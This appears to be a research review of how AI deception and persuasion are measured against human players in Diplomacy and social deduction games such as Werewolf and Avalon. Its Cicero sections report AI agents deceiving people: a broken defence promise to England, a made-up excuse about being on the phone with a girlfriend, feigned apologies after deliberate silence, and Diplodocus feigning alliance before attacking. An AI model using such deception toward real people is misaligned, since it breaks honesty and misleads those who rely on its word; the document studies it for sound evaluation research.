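Cicero is in the top 10% if players must have played at least two games, or at least three, to be counted, but not if the minimum is one, four or five. Bakhtin and colleagues used a minimum of two games for the top 10% claim and a minimum of five when they reported that Cicero came second of 19. Both statements are correct, but no single minimum in the table supports both, because only the winner among 19 competitors can be in the top 10%.

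The share of people whom Cicero outscored is more stable, at 89% when everyone is counted and between 91% and 94% under the stricter rules. "Cicero outscored about nine in ten of the people it played" is therefore a safer summary than "top 10%", which is true or false depending on one or two places in the ranking.

It makes sense to leave out the 37 of the 82 players who played only once, because the result of a single game depends heavily on luck. Six of them scored between 35% and 49%, above Cicero's average, while 13 scored zero. The standard deviation of the 37 scores, a measure of their spread, is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than their average of 10.7%. This justifies requiring some minimum number of games, but it doesn't favour two games over four. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the minimum before the first game.

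The ranking also puts the human players at a small disadvantage, because everyone except Cicero had to play against Cicero in every game on the list. This lowered the average person's score by about 1.9 points, from 14.3% to 12.4%. If we roughly correct for this by adding 1.9 points to every human average, a player who averaged 24.5% over six games overtakes Cicero. Cicero then drops to 5th of the 46 competitors with at least two games, which puts it in the top 10.9%. This correction is too crude to establish Cicero's true rank, but it shows that a small adjustment can move Cicero out of the top 10%.

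### The regular players

The 18 people who played at least five games with Cicero are the closest in the list to an experienced baseline group. The mean of their personal averages is 13.7%, or 14.4% when weighted by the number of games each person played. The other 64 people averaged 10.0% per game.

The regulars may have done better because weaker players gave up after a few defeats, because people improved with practice, or because those who were already good were keener to play. The list has no dates, so researchers cannot use it to separate these explanations. In all three cases, raising the minimum number of games removes lucky results but also narrows a broad group to a smaller, stronger one.

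Six of the 18 regulars were still weak players, with average scores below 6%. Two people played 11 games each, more than anyone else except Cicero, but one averaged 35.05% and the other 16.6%. Researchers therefore can't identify skilled baseline players by the number of games they played.

Only one regular player outscored Cicero, averaging 35.05%, which was 9.2 points higher. That gap could be luck. If single-game scores vary by about 16 points, as they did among the people who played once, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation) is about 5.4 points. The top scorer among 18 people has also usually been somewhat lucky. These games therefore don't settle whether Cicero was worse than the league's best regular player or about as good.

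Cicero's lead over the equal share is much more secure. By the same calculation, the standard error of a 40-game average is 2.5 points, so the lead of 11.5 points is about 4.6 standard errors. If Cicero's scores varied 50% more than the one-time players' scores, the lead would still be about three standard errors. Some people played in many of the games, which adds uncertainty, but hardly enough to erase a lead of this size. Cicero's average is also well above the regulars' average, so Cicero was above average in this league under every entry rule.

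Cicero also won a tournament within the league, but this adds little evidence. The tournament had 21 participants and eight games. Each participant could play up to six games and was ranked by the average of their best three, which favours people who play more. For example, someone who scores 45%, 30%, 20%, 5%, 0% and 0% averages 16.7% over all six games but gets a tournament score of 31.7%. Someone who can play only three games cannot discard any results. Only six of the 21 participants played five or more games, so most had little or no chance to discard a poor result.

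### What a platform rating measures

A player's rating on a gaming website is one possible source of the missing information about the opponents' skill. Most such ratings are based on Elo, the system used in chess. The system predicts a player's result from the ratings of everyone in the game, then raises the player's rating if the result is better than predicted and lowers it if it is worse.

The ratings on webDiplomacy, called Ghost Ratings, estimate skill relative to other players on the site. After a game with more than two players, the change in a player's rating is

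x × (actual score − expected score)

where x is the sum of all the players' ratings divided by 17.5 and by two weights, one for the type of map and one for the type of communication. In an ordinary game with messages, both weights are 1. If the seven ratings add up to 200, x is 11.4, so a player who was expected to score 20% but scores 35% gains 1.7 points. In a game without messages on the Ancient Mediterranean map, the weights are 2 and 4. The same surprise would then change the rating only an eighth as much.

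A rating of this kind summarises how someone did against particular people under particular rules. A high rating doesn't show whether a player won through deception, reliable alliances or clever moves. It can also change a good deal when the site alters the formula, even though the player's results stay the same. In *Ghost Rating V2*, chluke (2018) complained of being 4th in the classic game under the old version and 51st under the new one, and guessed that the new version included live games, in which chluke had often done badly because of the clock.

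Players are hard to compare across time formats because someone with a day to think about each message can plan carefully and check other players' stories, while a blitz player has to type fast and decide quickly. webDiplomacy now has a separate rating for live games, which a study of five-minute games should use, since the overall rating may come mostly from slow games.

Ratings from different platforms are even harder to compare because each platform has its own scale and its own rules for which games count. The older rules in the *Ghost-Rating FAQ* excluded webDiplomacy games that ended before autumn 1903 and gave less weight to unusual maps. Members warned in the forum thread *EIDRaS Ratings* that a rating based on only one year of games would mostly reflect who had played the most. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Judge Diplomacy Player Ratings*, a system for games played by email, starts every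 player at 1,000, while the ratings of seven webDiplomacy players can total just 200.

Converting the numbers to a common scale would not be enough, because players earn their ratings against people on their own platform. An average player in a strong group may be better than a leading player in a weak one, and the ratings won't show this if the two groups never play each other. Chess has the same problem within a single official system. In *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, Ghita compared official ratings from 2021 to 2025 and estimated that a rating of 2000 in Europe could be equivalent to 1700 in Asia. The usual Elo formula would give the European player an expected score of about 85% against the Asian player, but if Ghita is right, they would be evenly matched. Ghita was promoting a book on the subject, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the ratings of separate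 groups can easily diverge in this way.

To link two platforms, researchers would need people who play on both in the same time format, and such people may not be typical of either. Recruiting from one platform is simpler. The researchers could record each person's rating for the relevant format, the date and the number of rated games behind it, then group the players by skill and compare the AI with each group. Meta's team had already divided webDiplomacy accounts into five roughly equal groups by rating when training Cicero, so that it could imitate the messages of the top group. Dividing the 82 opponents in a similar way would have shown whether Cicero's lead came mainly from games against weak players or persisted against strong ones.

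## Experienced players of Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler

Researchers who test AI in social deduction games often call their human players experienced, but few check how well those people play. The strictest requirement in the studies below was that each person had played a thousand games of Werewolf. The AI system that faced this group in early 2025 won 12 of 20 games, but 20 games are too few to tell whether it was better than the people, worse or about as good. Studies with more games used people of unknown skill or had one person play in a group of AI players.

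### What "experienced" means

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the thousand-game rule to recruit 14 players. The rule keeps out novices, but as in the Cicero league, people who play often do not always play well. For a study of deception, a player's record as a werewolf would be more informative. Three of the nine players in this version are werewolves, so someone who has played a thousand games would have had that role in about 333 of them.

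Other researchers relied on self-reports. *Strategist* (2024), which tested an Avalon agent, recruited ten "experienced graduate students", who rated their own skill from 1 to 6. The experimenter also rated them, which is a useful check if the experimenter can recognise good play. The Avalon players in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* were students too, but the researchers called them generic, so the two groups may differ less than the labels suggest.

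Two Werewolf studies with the same lead researcher mixed skill levels. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) each had 16 volunteers, of whom two were new to the game, four knew the rules but had never played, and ten had played before, though possibly for only a single evening. The identical breakdown suggests that the same people may have taken part in both.

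He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, selected people by temperament instead. Twenty people answered a questionnaire about whether they tend to persuade others or go along with them, with more persuasive answers scoring higher. The researchers admitted the 12 who took between 700 and 1,400 seconds and scored at least 35. This removed people who rushed, but it may also have removed the least persuasive people, and neither criterion measured skill at Werewolf.

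For *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), Xu, Yu and colleagues recruited 160 people, requiring only that they be over 18 and fluent in English. The recruits are therefore closer to the general public than to hobbyists, although the study is often used as a reference point for "human-level" play.

### Win rates by role

Xu and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison. In their seven-player game, two werewolves face a seer, a doctor who can save one player each night, and three ordinary villagers. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to propose several things to say or do, then chose among them using a small network trained with rewards for winning. The researchers divided 140 people into 20 teams of seven, and each team played 30 games. All seven people played in ten of these games, and in the other 20 either the agent or a plain language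 model replaced one of them. Another 20 people each played ten games with six copies of the agent.

The table gives win rates by role and counts special roles such as the seer as villagers.

| Study | Other players | AI as wolf | Person as wolf | AI as villager | Person as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Six people | 67% | 66% | 36% | 38% |
| Xu and colleagues | Six copies of the agent | 70% | 67% | 30% | 28% |
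| Ye and colleagues | All-AI team against all-human team | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| He and colleagues | Seven language models | 9 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 |

Only the games with six other people compare an AI wolf with a human wolf against human targets. In those games, the agent's win rate was one percentage point higher than the human's. Each rate comes from 100 games, so the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point deficit to a 14-point lead for the agent. The plain language model won only 54% of its games as a wolf.

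Xu and colleagues concluded that their agent matched average humans, which fairly describes the people they recruited. But these people did not stay beginners for long, because each played about 27 of the team's 30 games, always with the same six teammates and opponents. They also knew which player was the AI, so the result applies to an openly labelled agent.

The agent that Ye and colleagues tested was a version of the open model Qwen2.5-72B. It learned first from 331 games that 17 experienced players had annotated with their reasoning, and then from games among a varied group of models. In the 20 games against experts, one side was all copies of the agent and the other was all people.

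The AI wolves won seven games out of ten against human experts, and the human wolves won five out of ten against copies of the agent. If the copies were better than the experts at spotting wolves, that alone could explain the 20-point gap, even if the AI was no better at deception. Games with experts on both sides would have provided the missing baseline.

Ye and colleagues describe the agent as on a par with high-level players. Its 12 wins in 20 games are consistent with that description, but also with a true win rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. An evenly matched side would win at least 12 of 20 games about a quarter of the time.

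In another 30 games, two to seven people played alongside several models, with players assigned at random. The agent won 61.8% of the time, the fourth-best rate of any player, while people averaged 54%. The reported uncertainty of 8.3 points, which is consistent with 21 wins in 34 appearances, is larger than the agent's 7.8-point lead over people. The overall win rate also can't show whether the agent won by lying well or by catching liars.

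People seem to be better deceivers than models in the games run by He and colleagues, where each person played with seven models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The wolves won eight of the ten games in which one wolf was a person, compared with nine of the 20 AI-only games used for comparison. If people and models were equally good wolves, people would do at least this well by chance about 7% of the time. The targets were all models, so even a larger sample would not show how well these people deceive other people.

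### One person among machines

*The Stackelberg Speaker* also had one person per game, but its agent is especially relevant because the researchers trained it to persuade. They borrowed from the economic model of Stackelberg competition, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. Here, the leader is the current speaker and the follower is the next one. The agent's main language model drafts a remark and lists three desired and three undesired replies. A second, smaller model then rewrites the remark. In training, the researchers rewarded the smaller model for making the desired replies more likely and the undesired ones less likely, as estimated by a third model.

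People won 40.0% of their 80 seven-player games, and the best agent won 44.1%. The standard error of the human figure is about 5.5 points, which is larger than the gap. The mix of roles matters too, because wolves won far more often than villagers in the study's AI-only games. Suppose that a person wins 80% of games as a wolf and 24% as a villager. With two wolves among seven players, the expected overall rate is

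(2/7 × 80%) + (5/7 × 24%) = 40%

This person would expect to be a wolf in about 23 of 80 games. Playing six more games as a wolf would raise the overall rate by 4.2 points and close the gap with the agent without any change in skill. Random assignment would produce six or more extra wolf games in about one in 12 such studies. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of games in each role, as Xu and colleagues did.

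In *CaM-Wolf*, people won 45.2% of their five-player games and the best agent won 46.8%, a gap of 1.6 points that is too small to mean much. The paper describes sixteen people playing five games each, which should make 80 games. No whole number of wins out of 80 gives 45.2%, so the figure must be based on a different number of games.

When a game has only one human player, researchers can't observe how people treat each other. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, the human player cast an average of 0.39 votes per game against the best agent and 1.58 against the most suspected one. There was no second human player, so researchers couldn't compare these figures with the number of votes a person would have received.

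### Avalon with and without conversation

The largest sample of hobbyists comes from ProAvalon, a website where people play Avalon. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) covers 2,189 games that people played there with DeepRole, a system that plans by estimating how much better other choices would have done. In games with four people, the human players did better with DeepRole as a teammate than with another person, on both the good and evil sides.

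DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages, so it could mislead people only through its votes and its choices on quests. Everyone knew which players were machines. The researchers describe the human players as avid but say they had no way to measure the players' absolute skill. All the human players came from ProAvalon, so the games support a comparison with that site's users but not with players elsewhere.

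*Strategist* is also limited because only ten of its 40 games included conversation, so the other 30 could not show anything about spoken or written persuasion. Each of its ten students played one game with conversation and three without, always as the only human among five copies of the agent.

### Agreement with expert votes in Secret Hitler

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models with records of human Secret Hitler games and with rule-based programs. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, agreed with expert human votes 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the rule-based programs.

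These figures measure how often a player makes the same decision as an expert, not how often it changes another player's decision. The programs matched the experts more closely than Llama did, but choosing a vote by fixed rules does not persuade anyone. A fascist may vote exactly like an expert and still reveal its role by talking, or may vote differently from an expert and win because an earlier lie has already convinced the liberals.

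Some agreement also occurs by chance, because each vote is a yes or a no. Suppose that experts vote yes 75% of the time, and a model votes yes 60% of the time without paying any attention to the game. They would agree on

(0.75 × 0.60) + (0.25 × 0.40) = 55%

of votes. Under these invented figures, Llama's 59.7% would be only slightly better than chance, and a program that always voted yes would score 75%.

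Bauer also measured how long deception lasted from round to round, which is closer to manipulation. Models playing fascists failed to sustain their deception and often revealed hidden information by accident. Their games were about 40% shorter than human games. However, their targets were also models, so this compares games among models with games among humans. The model games may have ended earlier because the fascists lied badly, because the liberals played differently from human liberals, or both.

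### Local customs

Experienced players have habits as well as skill, and habits that work in one group can fail in another. Even the rules of Werewolf vary. *Game Arena* (2026), a set of strategic games for comparing language models, uses an eight-player version with a seer and a doctor. Ye and colleagues used a nine-player version with a seer, a witch and a guard, in which the wolves can win by eliminating all three. Anyone who reveals that they hold one of these roles therefore shows the wolves one of their three targets. In the version Xu and colleagues used, the wolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number, so revealing a role is less risky.

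Communities also develop customs about when to claim a role. In a game that Ye and colleagues give as a training example, Player 5 is a werewolf who claims to be the witch. Player 2 argues that the claim must be true because nobody has disputed it, which is convincing only if players expect the real witch to object. An AI witch that stayed quiet to hide from the wolves might be playing sensibly by another group's standards, but in this game its silence would make the werewolf's claim more believable.

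A model can rely too much on such patterns. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained only on expert games or on games against itself could become rigid, doing well when two players claimed to be the seer but much worse when only one or more than three did. They got better results by training it with a wider range of opponents.

Breaking local customs can also reveal that a player is a machine. Ye and colleagues asked their experts to judge whether each other player was a person or an AI. The experts were right about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to its style of speech and its voting. They were right 53.0% of the time about a Qwen2.5 model trained on the annotated expert games, and 48.9% of the time about the final agent. GPT-4o is a different underlying model, so training may not explain the whole difference.

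An AI that does badly against regulars may therefore lack knowledge of the group's customs rather than the ability to deceive. A few hundred annotated games can apparently supply much of that knowledge. These games were in Chinese and included terms such as "goldwater", meaning a player whom the seer has checked and found innocent. An agent trained on them might lose its advantage in an English-speaking group with different customs. Researchers could test this by running the same AI with and without a guide to the group's customs.

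Conversations between regulars can also be hard for outsiders to follow. *InMind* (2025), which tested whether language models can learn an individual's reasoning style, recruited 73 "experienced players" of Avalon. They spoke Mandarin over voice chat and had 30 seconds per turn. They used terms such as *dui tiao*, which means claiming a role that someone else has already claimed. A judge who doesn't know the term could miss a direct accusation of lying.

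The Mafiascum corpus, which de Ruiter and Kachergis published in 2018, contains Mafia games that hobbyists played on an online forum. Cui and colleagues list it among the resources for detecting deception. Forum players can reread earlier posts before replying and may meet the same opponents again. A long message analysing everyone's votes might be normal there but would look odd among the Mechanical Turk workers, who typed a few words at a time against the clock. The same AI could therefore seem suspicious in one setting and ordinary in the other, even if it lied equally well in both.

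### Studies without human players

Many recent Werewolf studies use only AI players, partly because involving people takes much more time. *WOLF* (2025), which tests deception and its detection among language models, ran 100 simulated games in about 21 hours on one graphics processor. The 331 games that experts annotated for Ye and colleagues took more than 1,000 hours.

Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025), in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, tested agents that switch between supporting likely allies and attacking likely opponents. Switching gave the wolves their highest win rate with both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out human trials because of time and cost, and say they have not verified how well the agents would do against people. Cui and colleagues were similarly cautious about their AI-only games.

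Some studies include a "human evaluation" in which people watch games without playing. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), people judged records of nine-player Werewolf games without knowing which version of the model had played. Both versions played only on the good side, so the judgments can't show how well either would lie as a wolf.

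Participants in *Beyond What to Say* (2026) rated the dialogue in six games, knowing that all the players were AI agents. They first answered one question about their experience with Werewolf and took a seven-question quiz on the rules, repeating it until they got every answer right. The quiz ensured that they could follow a game, but someone who has never told or caught a lie in a game can still pass it.

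## Separating skill at the game from skill at manipulation

A player can win at Diplomacy through good moves, good deals or good lies, and a win rate alone does not show which mattered. Social deduction games have the same problem. *WOLF* notes that an earlier Werewolf test counted wins and eliminations without labelling which statements were lies. To separate skill at the game from skill at manipulation, researchers need to know what each player intended to do before anyone started talking. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded this in their 24 Diplomacy games, and found that Cicero was much better than people at winning but worse at persuading.

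### Plans, promises and orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited people from Diplomacy forums, including groups on Discord and Reddit. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Across all games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Games usually lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. The researchers did not report players' ratings. In their survey, only 8.3% of respondents disagreed that they were really good at Diplomacy, but this is the players' own opinion.

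The human players entered their planned moves before each negotiation. Cicero's language model writes messages to fit a set of intended moves, so the researchers logged those moves.

Suppose that player i sends player j a message that mentions a move m. Let P be the set of moves a player planned before the talking began, and F the set of orders the player finally submitted. If i suggests that j make the move, then

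persuasion = 1 if m is in F(j) and not in P(j), and 0 otherwise

If i promises to make the move, or agrees when j proposes it, then

broken commitment = 1 if m is not in F(i), and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea but agrees to send it to Sweden instead at England's suggestion. England has persuaded Germany if the fleet goes to Sweden, but Germany has broken a commitment if the fleet attacks England in Norway. Germany would also break the commitment by sending the fleet to Denmark to stop a French attack, even if its promise was sincere. The researchers count this as deception because England may have relied on the promise.

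A program extracted the moves from the messages. It looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that players reached over a long conversation. It also missed false offers of alliance, because these don't mention a specific move. It sometimes misread messages. When Italy promised to retreat from Serbia if another unit forced it out, the program recorded a promise to move to Serbia and then flagged Italy for breaking it.

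Experts checked the program's work on 4,792 messages. It correctly flagged 20 of the 28 broken commitments and raised 19 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 20/28, or 0.71. For persuasion, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.72.

### Better at winning, worse at persuading

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats. If all the players had been equally good, copies of Cicero would have won about 14 games. They would have won 20 or more by luck only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was clearly the stronger player.

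It also finished with more supply centres on average than people did in each of the seven countries. The lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria. People played France, the easiest country, 14 times and England only five times, so a simple average over all their games would make them look stronger than they were.

The measures of manipulation favoured the people:

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
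|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 |
| Persuasion success rate | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Broken commitments | 53 (0.76% of messages) | 35 (1.5% of messages) |

Both comparisons depend on what the researchers counted. Cicero sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while people sent one another about 16. Cicero and people both attempted persuasion in around 8% of their messages. Cicero made roughly 560 attempts, of which 60 succeeded, and people made roughly 180, of which 38 succeeded. In an average game, a copy of Cicero therefore changed a given person's moves about 0.22 times, compared with about 0.27 times for another person. Cicero was half as persuasive per attempt but had almost as much influence over a whole game because it wrote more. The gap in broken commitments also narrows when counted per game, to about 0.2 for Cicero and 0.25 for people.

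Dividing broken commitments by messages also makes a talkative player look more reliable, since small talk adds messages without adding promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a test of newer language models, instead divides broken promises by promises made. Its models always played France, and the promises they broke most often were to support another player or join an attack. One model, Kimi-K2, made twice as many promises to attack as the others did. A fair comparison with people would therefore need to consider the kinds of promises each side made as well as the number.

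The program's errors could also matter, because the expert check combined messages from people and from Cicero. If 65% of the alarms about Cicero were real but only about 32% of those about people were, the overall precision would still be 51%, but the difference in broken commitments per message would disappear. Researchers could test this by checking a larger sample of alarms separately for people and for Cicero.

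The players' own lie labels measure something different from broken promises, because players can lie about an alliance without promising any move, or make an honest promise and break it later. People marked 45 of their 2,276 messages to other people as lies, or 2.0%. The published figure is 0.6% because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all 7,395 messages that people sent, including those to Cicero. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but they agreed on only three.

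### Whether Cicero's messages helped it win

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three used Cicero's normal language in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old human games in the other 60.

The researchers then estimated how much the country and the type of message affected the final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 centres. This was about 14 times the effect of the most useful type of message, the one limited to moves, which added 0.2 centres compared with random messages.

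That ratio is very uncertain, because the effect of messages could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.9 centres. At the upper end, the country would matter only about three times as much as messages. The test also measures the effect of messages on copies of Cicero, which may respond to them less than people do. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee (2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". The researchers planned a better test, in which a version of Cicero that could discuss only moves would play against people.

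In another experiment, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave human players Cicero's suggestions in 12 games. Players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, with the type of help chosen at random each turn. People who saw only messages did slightly worse, while those who saw moves did slightly better. Those who saw both gained the most, so the messages may have had some value when they accompanied a good plan. But novices accepted only 6.3% of the suggested messages, and experienced players only 3.4%.

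### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who developed Cicero, describe its dialogue in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained the language model to write messages that matched a plan, then gave it the moves Cicero currently intended to make. One filter removed messages that contradicted the plan, and another withheld messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack. The first filter caught 65% of the contradictory messages in a test, and the researchers acknowledged that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans during the league games.

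Other statements from Meta went further. Meta AI's public page describes honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes "changes its mind" (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*).

Park and colleagues searched the transcripts of the league games and found what they call premeditated deception. Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

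The developers' best defence is that Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. Its plan might have been to defend England when it made the promise, and then changed a moment later. Park and colleagues reject this explanation because Cicero had already agreed on the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that the plan could technically have changed between every pair of messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. People who honestly change their plans usually tell anyone relying on the old ones, but Cicero didn't tell England.

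A system can also mislead people even if each message is honest when written. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern's suggestion that training may have favoured sincere promises that later created opportunities for betrayal. This would still be deception under Park and colleagues' definition, which does not require intent.

These examples disprove the claim that Cicero never deceived anyone, but they can't show that it deceived people more than a human player would have, because Park and colleagues do not give a human rate. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. If it had lied as often as the people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games said they lied to one another, it would have told about 104 lies. Several dozen examples would therefore be consistent with Cicero lying less than people do. The two sets of games had different formats, so 104 is only a rough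 guide. A better comparison would apply the same search to the messages Cicero's human opponents sent in the league.

The human rate also depends on who is playing. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that the best players learn that lying is a poor strategy. Goff may be unusually cooperative, but if he is right, Cicero could be more honest than casual players and less honest than experts. Honesty can also come from a lack of skill. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another developer, saying the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero couldn't judge how much a lie would damage later cooperation.

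A low rate of broken promises is hard to interpret. Someone who keeps 49 promises and breaks the one that decides the game has a rate of only 2%, but may be an excellent manipulator.

### Manipulation that the measures miss

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who was involved in developing Cicero. According to Zijlstra, Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had decided on a move that the player would dislike. It drafted honest messages about the move, but the filter rejected all of them as harmful to its position. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time and said that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this excuse as long as Cicero didn't use it on them repeatedly.

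Wongkamjan and colleagues' formulas would not count any of this as manipulation. A silent player makes no promise that could be broken, and the excuse concerns a past move, so it cannot conflict with the next set of orders. A person reading the conversation might notice the trick, especially after seeing the same excuse in several games. Researchers could also look for it automatically by recording when a player stops replying and whether an attack follows.

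Zijlstra also described manipulation without any messages. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, a Meta system for the silent version of Diplomacy, was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that did not need help, which Zijlstra understood as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

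One player's recollections cannot show how often either system did these things. But the filter does explain Cicero's silences, and Zijlstra suggests that Cicero learned the excuse from human players. If so, people use the same trick, and finding out who uses it more would require counting it in both groups.

### How people and language models negotiate

Researchers can also label the negotiation tactics in players' messages without judging which messages are deceptive. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) covers eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving compliments, offering reassurance and expressing personal thoughts. Li, Ng and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label messages from about 4,000 games between people. On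 a sample of 128 messages, language models given instructions and examples agreed with experts more closely than crowdworkers did.

Players who used these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The link was strongest for discussing moves, with a correlation of 0.24, and weakest for personal thoughts, at 0.13. Programs that predicted a player's success from these tactics were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple guess. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

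This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains. Good players may find better moves and also write more, and a player who is doing well has more reason to discuss plans. The number of sentences a player wrote was closely related to the use of every tactic. The labels also don't distinguish honest from deceptive uses, so a sincere compliment gets the same label as one meant to distract a neighbour from an attack.

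Li and colleagues then gave three language models the opening part of 1,000 human negotiations, had each model write the next reply, and compared the mix of tactics with that of the human players. Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, was closest to the human mix, and a small reasoning model based on Llama was furthest from it. All three had trouble imitating how people offer reassurance and express personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players made the models more similar to people.

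A model's similarity to people does not show how skilled it is, because a model that negotiates unlike the average player could be hopeless or better than everyone. The models wrote single replies and never played a full game, so nobody had a chance to believe or distrust them. To assess a model's skill, researchers would have to measure its success against real targets and compare it with that of people of known ability.

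### Grouping players by skill

Skill stratification means grouping human players by measured skill and comparing the AI with each group. Researchers should rate the players before the test, using earlier games in the same format. If they used the test games instead, people who happened to do well against the AI would be classed as experts, and the grouping itself would make the AI look weak against experts.

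The researchers then divide the players into groups, using cut-offs they chose in advance. Gu and colleagues used a simple version with two groups. Their novices were board game enthusiasts from university clubs who had never played Diplomacy, and their veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. This makes it clear who counts as a novice, but "veteran" is still vague.

The AI and each human group should play every role equally often. In Diplomacy, this means giving them all the same mix of countries. Researchers should also assign targets at random so that every group tries to manipulate the same mix of people.

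They can then fit a statistical model to all the persuasion attempts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bR + gA + c

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. R is a human player's rating above 1200, in hundreds of points, and is set to zero for the AI. A is 1 for the AI and 0 for people, and c adjusts for the country or role. The coefficient b measures how much persuasion improves with rating, and g is the difference between the AI and a person rated 1200. A person does as well as the AI when their R equals g/b.

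Suppose that a = −1.99, b = 0.15 and g = 0.48, and that everyone plays a country for which c is zero. The AI then succeeds in 18% of its attempts. People's results depend on their rating:

| Baseline players | Rating | Success rate | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1200 | 12% | 6 points |
| Regular players | 1500 | 18% | 0 points |
| Experts | 1800 | 25% | −7 points |

In this invented example, the AI is better at manipulation than novices, equal to regular players and worse than experts. It matches human players rated 1520. If a study pooled all the players, its result would depend on whom it recruited. The AI would lead by about 3 points if 60% of the human attempts came from novices, 30% from regulars and 10% from experts, but it would trail by about 4 if the novice and expert shares were swapped.

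Uneven roles could hide this pattern. If playing France raised c to 0.5, a novice's success rate would rise from 12% to 18%, which is the AI's rate in an ordinary country. Researchers who gave France mostly to novices and did not adjust for the country's advantage might conclude that skill hardly matters.

Gu and colleagues fitted a similar model with terms for country, turn, experience and type of advice. It predicted how many supply centres a player would gain, which is a measure of success at the game. Researchers could use the same approach for manipulation by predicting whether each attempt at persuasion succeeds.

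### Why equal ratings do not equalise manipulation

It might seem simpler to compare an AI only with people who have the same rating. But a rating measures how often someone wins, and people and AI systems can win in different ways. As a simplification, suppose that a player's rating is the sum of tactical skill T and skill at manipulation M. If an AI and a human have equal ratings, then

M(AI) − M(human) = T(human) − T(AI)

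An AI with 80 points for tactics and 40 for manipulation has the same total rating as a person with 50 and 70. The AI is 30 points worse at manipulation only because the researchers matched it with a person who makes up for weaker tactics by manipulating. The better an AI's moves are, the more manipulative its human match has to be. Someone who won as often as Cicero with worse moves would probably be unusually persuasive, so Cicero would look bad by comparison even if it persuaded better than most people.

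*SocialGym* (2026) had ten language models play 18 competitive games and found that six hidden-role games alone reproduced the overall ranking. In the negotiation games, nine of the ten models were within 27 rating points of one another, too close to tell apart. A large difference in overall rating could therefore be almost no evidence of which model negotiates better.

Researchers could give each player separate ratings for tactics and manipulation. They could rate tactics by having players find the best moves in fixed positions, and manipulation by measuring how well each player persuades the same group of people. Games without messages would test tactics less reliably because, as Diplodocus showed, a player can win someone's trust through moves alone.

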